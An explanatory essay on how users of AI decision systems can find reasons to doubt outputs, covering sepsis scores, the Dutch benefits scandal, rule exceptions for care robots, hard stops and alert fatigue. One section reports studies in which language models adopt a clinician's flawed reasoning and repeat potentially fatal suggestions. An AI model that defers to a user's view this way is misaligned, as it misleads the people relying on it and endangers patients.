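For the unusual patient, another alert should hardly worry the doctor, and the lack of one should hardly reassure her. She has to find out by other means, such as examining the patient, ordering blood cultures or asking a colleague. For the patient with the reassuring test, she has two good sources that disagree. She can repeat the test, look for something else that might have caused the alert, and keep watching the scores. A display that simply replaced 47% with a corrected figure would hide this difference. (The table assumes that successive scores go wrong independently. In practice, whatever misled the system once will often mislead it again, so a second score usually adds less.)

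Neither figure is enough to decide whether to treat, since even a 14% chance of a life-threatening condition may justify antibiotics. Undercutting an alert normally takes the doctor back towards what she believed before it, so she shouldn't treat an undercut alert as an all-clear. If she was already worried, she should stay worried. Whatever makes the patient unusual may even be a reason for concern. If he takes drugs that suppress the immune system, his risk might have been 20% before the alert, and the same weak alert would raise it to 27%.

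Doctors also need to know what the system has already taken into account. A normal temperature makes sepsis less likely, but if the system weighed it properly, the score already reflects it. A doctor who discounts the score because of the temperature counts it twice. Correlation neglect is the opposite mistake, as when a doctor already worried by a blood test becomes more worried because of an alert based on the same test. For a doctor who has seen the test result, it meets the formal definition of an undercutting defeater for the alert, even though the system is working perfectly. Showing which measurements contributed most to a score would help doctors avoid both mistakes.

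The hardest numbers to obtain are the two rates of 60%. A hospital that had scored 200 unusual patients would expect only about 20 to have sepsis. If the system detected 12 of the 20, its true detection rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The hospital could warn doctors that nobody had shown the system to work for these patients, but it couldn't tell them how much to discount an alert.

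### Five sources of error

Engineers use a procedure called failure mode and effects analysis to anticipate mechanical failures. A team lists the ways a product could fail, estimates how likely and how serious each failure would be, and decides what to do about it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply the procedure to the information a system gives its users. For each way an output could be wrong, the team asks what would reveal the error and how to get that information to the user. They start from five sources of error.

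| Source of error | Example | Defeaters they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | A system mistakes a dog in a video for a cat | Undercutting: high uncertainty, or a map showing that the system relied mostly on the grass. Rebutting: a separate system detects barking |
| Shifted data | A model of job prospects is older than a new programme for people with certain skills | Undercutting: a notice that the case is an outlier or that conditions have changed. Rebutting: the job seeker qualifies for the programme |
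| Missing features | The model counts only school degrees as education | Rebutting: the job seeker has since learned to code |
| Bias | A system rejects a woman but recommended a man with the same qualifications | Rebutting, in their view: the output changes when only her gender changes |
| Spurious correlation | A system predicts criminality from faces | Undercutting: research shows no such link |

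Evidence that a correlation is spurious differs from other defeaters because it applies to every output. If faces have no link to crime, for example, warning users in each case makes no sense, and the organisation should not use the system at all. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore advise designers to consult the scientific literature before building anything.

Visual explanations of what a system relied on are a doubtful source of defeaters. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions from language models, cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations did not remove the effect.

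Outlier warnings have a more basic problem. Buijsman and colleagues describe outlier detection methods as readily available, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the popular ones measure something other than whether an input is unlike the training data. Some measure how far an input lies from the training data in the features the model has learned. Others measure how unsure the model is about the label. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes both from an aeroplane, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a cat. It may also be unsure about an ordinary cat that looks a little like a dog.

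Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a common method could recognise pictures of dogs as outliers. The method scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because training had not required the model to distinguish cats from dogs. Larger models and more training data did not solve the underlying problem.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) distinguishes recognising unusual inputs from predicting which outputs are wrong. A system may handle some unusual patients well and make mistakes on ordinary ones, so even a perfect outlier detector would not reliably identify errors, and the absence of a warning is no reason to trust a score. If a hospital already knows that the training data included no pregnant women, it should check the patient's record for pregnancy instead of relying on an outlier detector.

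Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and it leaves out faulty input. Yet their main example involves faulty input, since the identification equipment on the Vincennes was monitoring the wrong place. A laboratory can mix up two blood samples, and the painkillers in a NarxCare history may have been prescribed for a dog. The system may then process the data correctly and still give a misleading answer. Useful defeaters here include the age of each measurement, a physically implausible value, and a mismatch between two records.

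A team also needs to record what it finds. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a format for recording challenges to the argument that a whole system is safe. Each card gives the reason for including or dismissing a defeater, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. For individual recommendations, a team should also record whether the defeater rebuts or undercuts and whether the system already uses the information. A card on immunosuppressive drugs, for example, might assume that the training data contained few patients who take them. If the hospital later retrains the system on such patients, the team will know to reconsider the warning.

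### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax agency added an algorithm to its system for checking benefit applications. The algorithm gave each application a risk score and labelled some as potentially fraudulent. It wrongly labelled many people with dual nationality, and officials often accepted its labels. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the agency's use of dual nationality in its risk models was unlawful and discriminatory. The affair and the agency's unnecessarily harsh approach to fraud both played an important part in the government's resignation in 2021.

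Officials had the final say on whether to treat an applicant as a suspect, but managers had deliberately given them as little information as possible. Officials saw only whether the system considered an application suspicious, with no reasons and nothing to check it against. Once they had decided to investigate, they could look at all the data, but this took a long time. They often read the files of people labelled as possible fraudsters very critically, and small errors on a form could lead to penalties. Officials therefore saw evidence of an applicant's honesty only after the label had given them a reason to doubt it.

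Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use their list to identify what the agency could have shown officials earlier. To help officials catch ordinary inaccuracy, the system could have displayed its uncertainty and the features that weighed most heavily. It would have done this only for applications it labelled suspicious, so that officials would not have too much to read. The agency could also have kept a log of combinations of features that had previously led to wrong decisions.

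A rebutting defeater can be found by looking at how the known fraud worked. Bulgarian criminals had encouraged people to register at fake Dutch addresses and claim benefits, so an applicant who had lived at the stated address and paid taxes for several years was probably honest. Officials would first have to know whether the algorithm had already used this information, just as a doctor has to know whether a score includes the patient's temperature.

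The criminals had also moved on to other regions and methods. Many people working with the system knew this, but the agency did not update the model. A message could have told officials that a label based largely on Bulgarian nationality might reflect an outdated pattern. Applicants could have supplied missing information, such as proof of address or a statement from the childcare provider, but the first stage of the review gave them no opportunity to do so. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest telling applicants which features had counted against them. This would help honest people respond, but it would also help fraudsters adapt. For example, the agency used the distance between home and childcare provider as an indicator, and this became widely known after a few years.

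Their treatment of bias is less convincing. They propose that the system check whether changing only a protected feature, such as nationality, would change the label, and they class a positive result as a rebutting defeater. But their definition requires a rebutting defeater to make fraud less likely on its own. If the algorithm would have cleared the same person with a single nationality, that shows a fault in the algorithm but is almost no evidence of whether this person committed fraud. The result is therefore an undercutting defeater, which is how they class a general warning about bias earlier.

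The label with nationality removed gives the applicant only weak support. Even if it comes from a fairer and perhaps better algorithm, it shares all its other data and faults with the original label. The rejected job applicant is a similar case. The system's recommendation of an equally qualified man may mean that it underrated her or that it overrated him.

Reclassifying the bias defeater would not have left Dutch applicants worse off. Once an official sets the label aside, she again has no particular reason to suspect the applicant. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a biased sepsis score, because the hospital still has to find out whether the patient is ill.

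Bias can also be wrong without making a system less accurate. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp consider it plausible that biased systems are generally less accurate, but accept that this doesn't follow automatically. Even if nationality did help to predict fraud, using it would be unlawful. No defeater would reveal that problem, because defeaters concern only whether a conclusion is justified, so such cases need a prohibition.

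Defeaters probably would not have prevented the scandal. The agency decided in June 2019 to stop including dual nationality in its database queries, yet it kept requesting and using the data even after the authority's ruling. Managers who chose to show officials only a label were unlikely to add reasons to doubt it. When a team finds a defeater that applies to a whole group of people, it should usually repair the system, as the Vincennes investigators proposed for the range gate. If the agency had instead put a warning on every dual national's file, each of them would have depended on an official heeding it.

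### Defeaters that people supply

People also bring their own defeaters. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or to guess a person's profession from a short biography. They define intuition as the beliefs and rules of thumb that people bring from knowledge or experience. They found three ways that intuition led participants to override the AI.

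Some participants had a strong view of the answer itself. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that some drivers earn good money for a hard job, which was a rebutting defeater drawn from knowledge the system lacked. Others had undercutting defeaters, because they disagreed with the weight the AI gave to a feature such as age or noticed signs that the AI was unreliable.

Participants' intuitions were often wrong. When the AI was right and a participant's first answer was wrong, the participant's final answer was still wrong in 28% to 42% of cases, depending on the task and type of explanation. Some participants also discounted predictions that gave a lot of weight to gender. They may have had a good moral reason to do so, but if women in the data did earn less, ignoring gender would have made the predictions less accurate.

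The experiment also compared two sources of undercutting defeaters. One display showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The other showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. Participants were right about 60% of the time alone, 61% to 64% with the feature weights and 71% with the similar cases. The AI was right 62.5% of the time, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included many cases it got wrong.

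Similar cases helped most when the AI had been wrong about them too. Participants who saw similar cases made 78 decisions in which the AI was wrong. In 23 of these, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, and participants decided correctly in 20. In the 33 where it had been right about both, they decided correctly in only 9. The AI was never wrong about both similar cases when its current prediction was correct, so this signal produced no false alarms. Feature weights, by contrast, seemed to interfere with people's own judgement, and one participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less".

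The study was small, and most participants had a graduate degree and experience with machine learning. But it suggests a defeater that many organisations could test, because they would only need to record how past cases turned out. A bank could show a loan officer how the model had done on the most similar past loans. The bank would know much less about applicants it had refused, since it never learns whether they would have repaid.

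To use what people know, an organisation also has to ask for it. A general question such as "Do you agree?" invites a yes. It is more useful to ask a nurse what she has noticed that isn't in the record, or to ask an applicant what has changed since the last tax return. Their answers may rebut a recommendation.

### When the AI gives reasons

A language model usually gives reasons for its answer, which provide more places to look for defeaters. A doctor can check whether the laboratory result it mentions is really in the record, whether that result supports the diagnosis, and whether other evidence points to a different one. With only a risk score, she can make only the last check.

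Doctors do respond to bad reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), they rejected a model's reasoning as circular or hallucinated in 50 cases, and they ranked its final answer first in only one of them. But finding a flaw in the reasoning undercuts the answer without showing that it is wrong, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

This distinction is hard to apply to citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. For each question, they then saw an answer from a system called CORA with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

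When CORA was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician resisted the wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The citations may not explain all of this difference, since physicians who already doubted an answer may have judged its sources more harshly, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

Physicians also rejected many correct answers that seemed to lack support. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases where a source seemed to support it, but in only 34% where none did. Yet CORA was right on about 66% of the questions for which most raters found no supportive source, compared with 93% of the others. When the two disagreed, one was right and no source seemed supportive, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. A missing citation was therefore an undercutting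 defeater, but a fairly weak one, and many physicians acted as if it had rebutted the answer.

Explanations without sources can make errors harder to notice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when a language model's answer was wrong, people answered correctly 31.8% of the time if they saw only sources, 21.8% with neither sources nor an explanation, and 17.2% with only an explanation. Adding an explanation to the sources reduced accuracy to 23.1%. The study suggests that users without expertise judge an explanation by its fluency, and language models are nearly always fluent. Contradictions within an explanation are a better sign of error, and software could point them out.

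A doctor might also ask the model whether it agrees with her, but its agreement is weak evidence if it has already been given her view. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight language models. Without an expert clinician's reasoning, the models listed at least three of the expert's suspected diagnoses in 66% of runs. With it, they did so in 94%, even though they were told to do their own analysis.

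When the clinician's reasoning instead left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often, on average, than when they worked alone. The loss was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the clinician was uncertain, and this recovered the lost accuracy.

Running a model repeatedly can also expose weak recommendations. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times with each model and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the rate at which models repeated a clinician's potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%. A recommendation that disappears in repeated runs deserves doubt, though a model can also make the same mistake every time.

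Language models could search for defeaters themselves, but their ability to reason about them varies widely. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,440 formal puzzles in which new information can overturn or restore a conclusion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45% of them completely, with success falling from 57.5% on the simplest third to 35% on the most complex third. Models may improve quickly, since training on such puzzles raised a small model's success on new ones from 20% to 53%. The puzzles state all their rules, whereas a doctor often has to discover which facts matter.

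A cautious way to use a model here is to give it the patient's record and the recommendation, without the doctor's opinion, and ask which facts would count against the recommendation and where they appear in the record. The doctor can then check each fact herself, so she doesn't have to trust the model's conclusion. The model may still miss relevant facts, and it can't find any that were never recorded.

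## Writing exceptions and stops as rules

If a computer can detect a defeater, people don't have to watch for it. For example, if a sepsis system was trained without data from pregnant patients, the software can withhold its score whenever the record shows a pregnancy. This is an exception, a written rule that withdraws or replaces a recommendation when a stated condition holds. Exceptions are harder to write than they look, because everyday words such as "unless" leave open some cases that a program has to decide.

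### The curtains rule

Some robotics researchers write exceptions as SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. The rules take the form "when trigger then response, unless condition, in which case alternative". In the standard example, a nursing-home robot should open the curtains when a resident asks, unless the resident is undressed. In that case it should leave them closed and explain why, unless the resident is highly distressed, in which case it should open them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates this example into logic.

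These researchers call each "unless" clause a defeater. In the terms used so far, the clause is an exception, and the defeater is the information that makes it apply, such as the fact that the resident is undressed.

Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, Troquard and colleagues interpret "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". The words "in which case C" add a second statement, "if B, then C". The curtains rule then becomes three statements:

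- If the resident asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If the resident asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, leave the curtains closed and explain why.
- If the resident asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open the curtains.

Let a mean that the resident asks, d that the resident is dressed and h that the resident is highly distressed. Let o, n and s be the duties to open the curtains, not to open them and to explain. In symbols, the rule is

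(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Each further exception adds one more statement. Standard software can then work out the robot's duties from what its sensors detect. (The problem is coNP-complete, so in the worst case a very large set of rules could take too long to process.)

### Why "unless" is not "or"

"Unless" leaves open what happens when the exception applies. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she will be absent if she is in Rome, but her absence is not part of the sentence's meaning, because a speaker can add without contradiction that she may join remotely from Rome. Reading "unless" as an exclusive "or", meaning one or the other but not both, would rule this out. A robot programmed with that reading could never open the curtains for an undressed resident, however distressed.

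The inclusive "or", which allows both parts to be true, is logically equivalent to Quine's reading. For a single "unless" it is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't specify what to do when the condition holds. A robot that opened the curtains at every request would comply with "open the curtains unless the resident is undressed". The rule specifies what to do when the resident is undressed only if it adds a clause beginning "in which case".

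Using "or" to write a rule with two exceptions gives wrong answers. Assadi and Inverardi (2026) point out in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* that two natural ways of chaining "or" are not equivalent. If the rule becomes "open the curtains, or the resident is undressed, or the resident is highly distressed", the robot has no duty to open the curtains for a distressed resident, even one who is fully dressed. If it becomes two rules, "open unless undressed" and "open unless highly distressed", the second requires the robot to open the curtains when the resident is calm but undressed.

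Assadi and Inverardi therefore replace "unless" with a sequence of tests: if the resident is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the resident is not highly distressed, leave them closed; otherwise, open them. These tests give the same decisions as the three statements above. However, their general template tests conditions in the order the original rule lists them, which works only if someone has first reworded the conditions, as here from "undressed" to "dressed". If the first test were whether the resident had asked, the robot would open the curtains before checking any exception.

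Another ambiguity affects a rule that *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) reproduces for DAISY, a triage robot for emergency departments. The robot must not examine patients of a certain religion, unless the user directs otherwise, unless there is a medical emergency. On Troquard and colleagues' main reading, the second exception matters only when the first already applies, so the robot still may not examine a patient in an emergency if the user has given no direction. They also mention another way to bracket the clauses, in which an emergency lifts the ban by itself. This is presumably the intended meaning. Both readings give the same answers in the curtains example, so testing a method on it would not reveal the problem.

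### A drug recommendation with two exceptions

The same form works for a recommendation to a doctor. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it are much more likely to bleed if they also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (TMP-SMX), an antibiotic. The following rule is invented to show the form and is not medical guidance:

When a doctor orders TMP-SMX for a patient who takes warfarin, the system recommends another antibiotic. If no other antibiotic would treat the infection well, it recommends TMP-SMX and a clotting test within three days, unless the patient is already bleeding. In that case, it makes no recommendation and calls a pharmacist.

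A table of all the possible cases is safer to approve than this sentence.

| Would another antibiotic work well? | Is the patient bleeding? | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Recommends another antibiotic |
| Yes | Yes | Recommends another antibiotic |
| No | No | Recommends TMP-SMX and a clotting test |
| No | Yes | Makes no recommendation and calls a pharmacist |

The second row, which follows Troquard and colleagues' main reading, is probably a mistake. The patient is bleeding while on warfarin, and the system only suggests a different antibiotic. With the other bracketing, it would call a pharmacist. A committee could easily approve the sentence without noticing that it had to choose between the two bracketings.

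The program also needs a way to handle missing information. In Troquard and colleagues' sample programs, a resident counts as undressed unless recorded as dressed, which errs on the side of privacy. The same convention would count a patient as not bleeding if nobody had recorded any bleeding. When there is no record either way about bleeding, the system should ask the doctor.

Some conditions are also vague. Assadi and Inverardi turn them into degrees between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a sock counts for 0.12 and a hat for 0.11 towards being dressed, so a resident wearing only these falls short of the 0.8 threshold. They estimate distress from age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate, so a fever might make a resident count as highly distressed. Using degrees lets a computer apply the rule, but people still have to choose the numbers.

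### Withdrawing and replacing a recommendation

The word "defeater" has a narrower meaning in defeasible logic, a formal system for drawing conclusions that new information can overturn. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) describes its three kinds of rule. A strict rule's conclusion always follows from its premises, while a defeasible rule's conclusion follows unless there is contrary evidence. A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. If two rules conflict, a separate ranking determines which prevails.

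Di Florio and colleagues give the example of who may engage in credit activities such as lending. By default nobody may, but a credit licence overrides the default, a ban overrides the licence, and insolvency leads to a ban. Someone who is licensed but insolvent is therefore not allowed to lend. The researchers call an explanation stable if no further facts could overturn it. "She has a licence" is not a stable explanation for letting someone lend, because she may turn out to be insolvent, whereas "she is insolvent" is a stable explanation for stopping her. A rule's author can use this test to identify which facts a system must check before it recommends anything.

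A SLEEC defeater can block one response and supply another, which makes it easy to misuse. Undercutting a sepsis score doesn't show that the patient is at low risk, so the rule for pregnant patients may withdraw the score but must not replace it with "low risk". The rule should still specify what happens next. Another DAISY rule requires the robot to examine a patient within 30 minutes unless the patient is stressed. It includes no alternative, so a stressed patient could wait indefinitely without anyone breaking the rule. When an exception withdraws a recommendation, it should normally assign the case to a person and set a deadline.

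### A patient who refuses medicine

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) applies the form to a harder case, in which a patient refuses medicine from a care robot. Respecting the patient's autonomy conflicts with preventing harm, and the paper's rules resolve the conflict according to how critical the medicine is. If it is critical and urgent, as with an asthma inhaler, the robot administers it and calls for support immediately. If it is critical but less urgent, the robot first waits two hours. If it is not critical, as with a vitamin, the robot does not administer it but counts the refusal. After ten refusals in a row, it calls for support and resets the counter.

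Townsend and colleagues then write these rules in a SLEEC programming language, and the code differs from the prose in three ways. The prose applies the two-hour wait to medicines of moderate or low urgency, but the code applies it only when urgency is below medium, so the robot would give a medicine of medium urgency within a minute. The code also requires action "within" two hours, so the robot could act at once instead of waiting. And for non-critical medicine, the code counts refusals but doesn't forbid the robot from giving it. A nurse or lawyer who approved the prose would probably not notice these differences in the code.

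Even the prose omits an important exception. Adults able to decide for themselves can generally refuse even life-saving treatment, but no condition in these rules concerns the patient's ability to decide. Townsend and colleagues don't claim that their choices are morally right. They want doctors, carers and patients to make the choices and the robot only to carry them out, but they leave consulting these people to future work. They also acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that people will find every defeater.

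### What checking tools find

Software can find some of these problems before anyone uses the rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that translates rules into logic and runs five checks. In the table, the smoke alarm example comes from that paper, the last example comes from Townsend and colleagues' code, and the others are invented.

| Check | What it finds | Example |
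|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every case | A rule that nobody can ever follow without breaking another | One rule requires the robot to give refused insulin within a minute, and another forbids giving any refused medicine for an hour |
| Conflict in some situations | Rules that clash only when certain events coincide | A smoke alarm requires the robot to call the emergency services, but a person lying on the floor has not agreed to a call |
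| Redundancy | A rule that others already imply | "Record refused vitamins", when another rule requires the robot to record every refusal |
| Over-restriction | Rules that together prevent the system from doing its job | The robot may give medicine only with a nurse present, but may not enter a room where a nurse is working |
| Gap | Harmful behaviour that breaks no rule | The robot gives a vitamin to a patient who has refused it |

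Kolyakov and colleagues had eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor, write rules for several systems. Their 233 rules contained 40 such problems, about one for every six rules, so even careful authors need the checks.

But the tools treat the words in a rule as labels without meanings. Feng and colleagues describe two rules for a low battery, one that mutes notifications and another that sends the user a warning. A person can see that these conflict, but earlier tools could not detect the conflict. Feng and colleagues therefore have a language model suggest which actions are incompatible, then let people who know the field correct its suggestions. Somebody also has to name the harmful behaviour before the tools can find a gap, and no logical check can establish whether two hours is a safe time to wait for a particular drug.

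### A hard stop on two drugs

A hard stop prevents a person from proceeding without outside permission, whereas the exceptions so far constrain a machine. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (2018) contrasts hard stops with soft stops, which usually require only that the user acknowledge a message. Hospitals use hard stops partly because clinicians dismiss most ordinary alerts.

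Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly absolute stop on prescribing warfarin together with TMP-SMX (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*). Starting in August 2006, they randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. Half got an alert that blocked the second drug. They could override it by phoning the pharmacist, or by entering that the patient needed TMP-SMX to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered the pneumonia reason only seven times. For the other half, a pharmacist phoned the clinician to warn of the risk, as was usual at the hospitals.

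The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the other group that would have set off an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, but a difference remained at the end.

The stop also delayed needed treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders set off the alert. One patient waited three days for TMP-SMX, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics review board still ended the trial early. Before the trial began, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether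 a control group was ethical.

The researchers' measure of success could not distinguish a doctor who avoided a dangerous combination from one who gave up on a drug the patient needed. They also did not establish how much bleeding the stop prevented. The trial therefore shows that a hard stop can change what doctors prescribe, but not whether this one did more good than harm.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays, though Strom and Schinnar don't identify it as a cause. The alert prohibited combining warfarin with TMP-SMX except when the patient urgently needed TMP-SMX. A doctor ordering TMP-SMX could phone the pharmacy about an urgent need. But a doctor ordering warfarin for a patient already on TMP-SMX was told only to discontinue the TMP-SMX, even though that patient might urgently need both. A table of cases would have exposed the missing instruction.

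Later research has not settled when hard stops are worthwhile. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts in general. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, including 8 of the 13 randomised trials, but few studies measured effects on patients, and most of the 69 did not meet the review's quality criteria. The review still uses the Philadelphia trial as its example of a near-hard stop with unintended consequences.

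Hard stops may do better where waiting is less dangerous. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (2019) describes a study by Procop and colleagues in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned after only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years. That figure excludes the doctors' time on the phone, and a low override rate doesn't prove that the other tests were unnecessary. How often a stop appears may also matter. One study, in a review of hard stops quoted by TechTarget, attributed clinicians' acceptance to the small number of stops they met.

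### Who makes the judgement

Rules move some of the judgement in a decision from the user to the rule's author. After North Carolina passed the STOP Act, which limits opioid prescriptions, healthcare administrators built the limits into their record systems. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (2021), one administrator explains that the alerts are there "so they cannot prescribe for more than that". Other systems gave only a warning, or filled in a default of three, five or seven days' supply. Legislators had decided how much was enough, and administrators decided how hard it would be to depart from that amount, though neither group had examined the patient.

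One advantage of rules is that the people writing them can take time, consult several professions and record their reasons, which a doctor on a busy night shift usually can't. Townsend and colleagues ask rule-writers to imagine that they don't know whether they will be the doctor or the patient, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. They cite experiments in which people who reasoned this way were more likely to protect the worst off. Other people can also inspect a written rule and hold its writers to account, which is much harder with the habits of individual doctors.

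This argument works well for facts that authors can know in advance, such as a drug interaction. It is weaker for facts about a particular patient. Careful deliberation can also still go wrong, as the review board's early confidence shows. The board discovered the problem because it had required the researchers to monitor the trial monthly. A hospital should likewise give each rule a named owner, who sees every override and looks for delayed treatment. Without an owner, the doctor at the bedside may have to answer for a delay the rule caused.

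An exception that only withdraws a recommendation needs the least certainty, because it returns the decision to the doctor. An exception that replaces the recommendation needs more evidence, since the doctor may follow the replacement just as readily. A hard stop makes sense only if the harm is serious, the computer can reliably detect the danger, and someone with the authority to lift the stop is available quickly. For example, if only a pharmacist can lift a stop and the pharmacy closes at night, no one can lift it until morning.

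## Setting warnings that people will heed

Unlike a hard stop, a warning leaves the person free to follow the recommendation, so it helps only if they take notice. Every warning also takes time, and people who see many false ones may start to ignore the rest. Designers must therefore decide how strong a defeater must be before the system shows it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp leave this question open, but they expect the answer to depend on the stakes, since people should be more certain before ordering a missile strike than before rejecting a job candidate. They also accept that some users may make worse decisions when they have more evidence to weigh.

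### Why most warnings are false

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a detector looks for signs of error. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the wrong recommendations, or 40 of the 50. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it doesn't flag 90% of the correct ones, but it does flag the other 95. Staff get 135 warnings, and about 30% of them are for recommendations that are wrong.

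If a better AI makes only 10 errors, the same detector flags 8 of them along with 99 correct recommendations, so only 7.5% of the 107 warnings staff get are right. The detector works as well as before, but each warning is much less likely to be right because there are fewer errors to find. An organisation that upgrades its AI should therefore reconsider its warnings.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention the opposite kind of message, a "confirmer", which tells users that the system has found no defeaters. Only 10 of the first AI's 865 recommendations without a warning are wrong, so a confirmer would usually be true. But those 10 are a fifth of all the AI's errors, and the reassuring message would appear next to each one.

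### What a warning costs

Whether a warning is worth showing depends on the cost of an interruption and the cost of a missed error. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, given what the detector has found, and let h be the chance that a person who sees the warning corrects the error. If following a wrong recommendation does harm L and an interruption costs c, the warning is worth showing when

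p × h × L > c, which means p > c / (h × L)

For example, suppose an interruption takes three minutes of a loan officer's time, and following a wrong recommendation does as much damage as losing 100 minutes. If she corrects every error that a warning points out, the threshold is 3%, and the detector is worth using with either AI. If she corrects only a quarter of them, the threshold rises to 12%, and the detector is worth using with the AI that makes 50 errors but not with the one that makes 10.

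When an error would do more damage, a warning can be right less often and still be worth showing. If the damage were 100 times as great, being right once in 800 times would be enough, though few people would keep reading such warnings.

Many detectors produce a score, and the designer chooses how high it must be to trigger a warning. To choose, the designer needs to know what share of the *extra* warnings from a looser setting would be right. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60% of errors and flags 2% of right recommendations. With 50 errors, it produces 49 warnings, 30 of them right. The looser setting adds 86 warnings and catches 10 more errors, so about 12% of the extra warnings are right. If there are only 10 errors, the looser setting adds 81 warnings and catches 2 more errors, so 2.5% of the extra warnings are right, which is below the threshold even for a loan officer who heeds every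 warning.

The number of warnings may also affect the share that people heed. If staff act on 90% of the correct warnings when they get 49 warnings in total, but on only 60% when they get 135, the strict setting leads to 27 corrections and the loose one to 24.

False warnings can also make people reject correct recommendations. Suppose staff using the better AI fix 4 of the 8 errors that the detector flags. If they also reject more than 4 of the 99 correct recommendations it flags, the warnings cause more errors than they remove.

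### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Hospitals have long dealt with a similar problem. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks it against the patient's allergies and other drugs and may show an alert. The alert is about a possible problem with the doctor's own order rather than an AI's recommendation, but it also has to compete for her attention.

Clinicians override most alerts about drug interactions, meaning that they keep the order anyway. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8% across the studies it combined, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The loss of attention that comes with too many alerts is usually called "alert fatigue", but O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent way of measuring it.

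Reviewers considered from 3.2% to over 90% of the overrides inappropriate, depending on the study. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), found a similar spread for interaction alerts, with 0% to 95% of overrides appropriate, compared with 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so much of the variation probably comes from differences in the alerts, the hospitals and the standards for judging overrides.

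Clinicians may be missing most of the alerts that matter even when most of their overrides are appropriate. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* (2024), intensive care staff override about 90% of interaction alerts, and 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the risks are minor. Out of 100 alerts, staff therefore accept about 10 and wrongly override about 14. Even if they were right to accept all 10, they would be acting on only 10 of the roughly 24 alerts that deserved a response.

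Even when unimportant alerts are removed in advance, clinicians may override many of the rest. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined primary care practices that had already screened their drug interaction alerts for importance, and clinicians accepted only 40% of them. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or harm to the heart.

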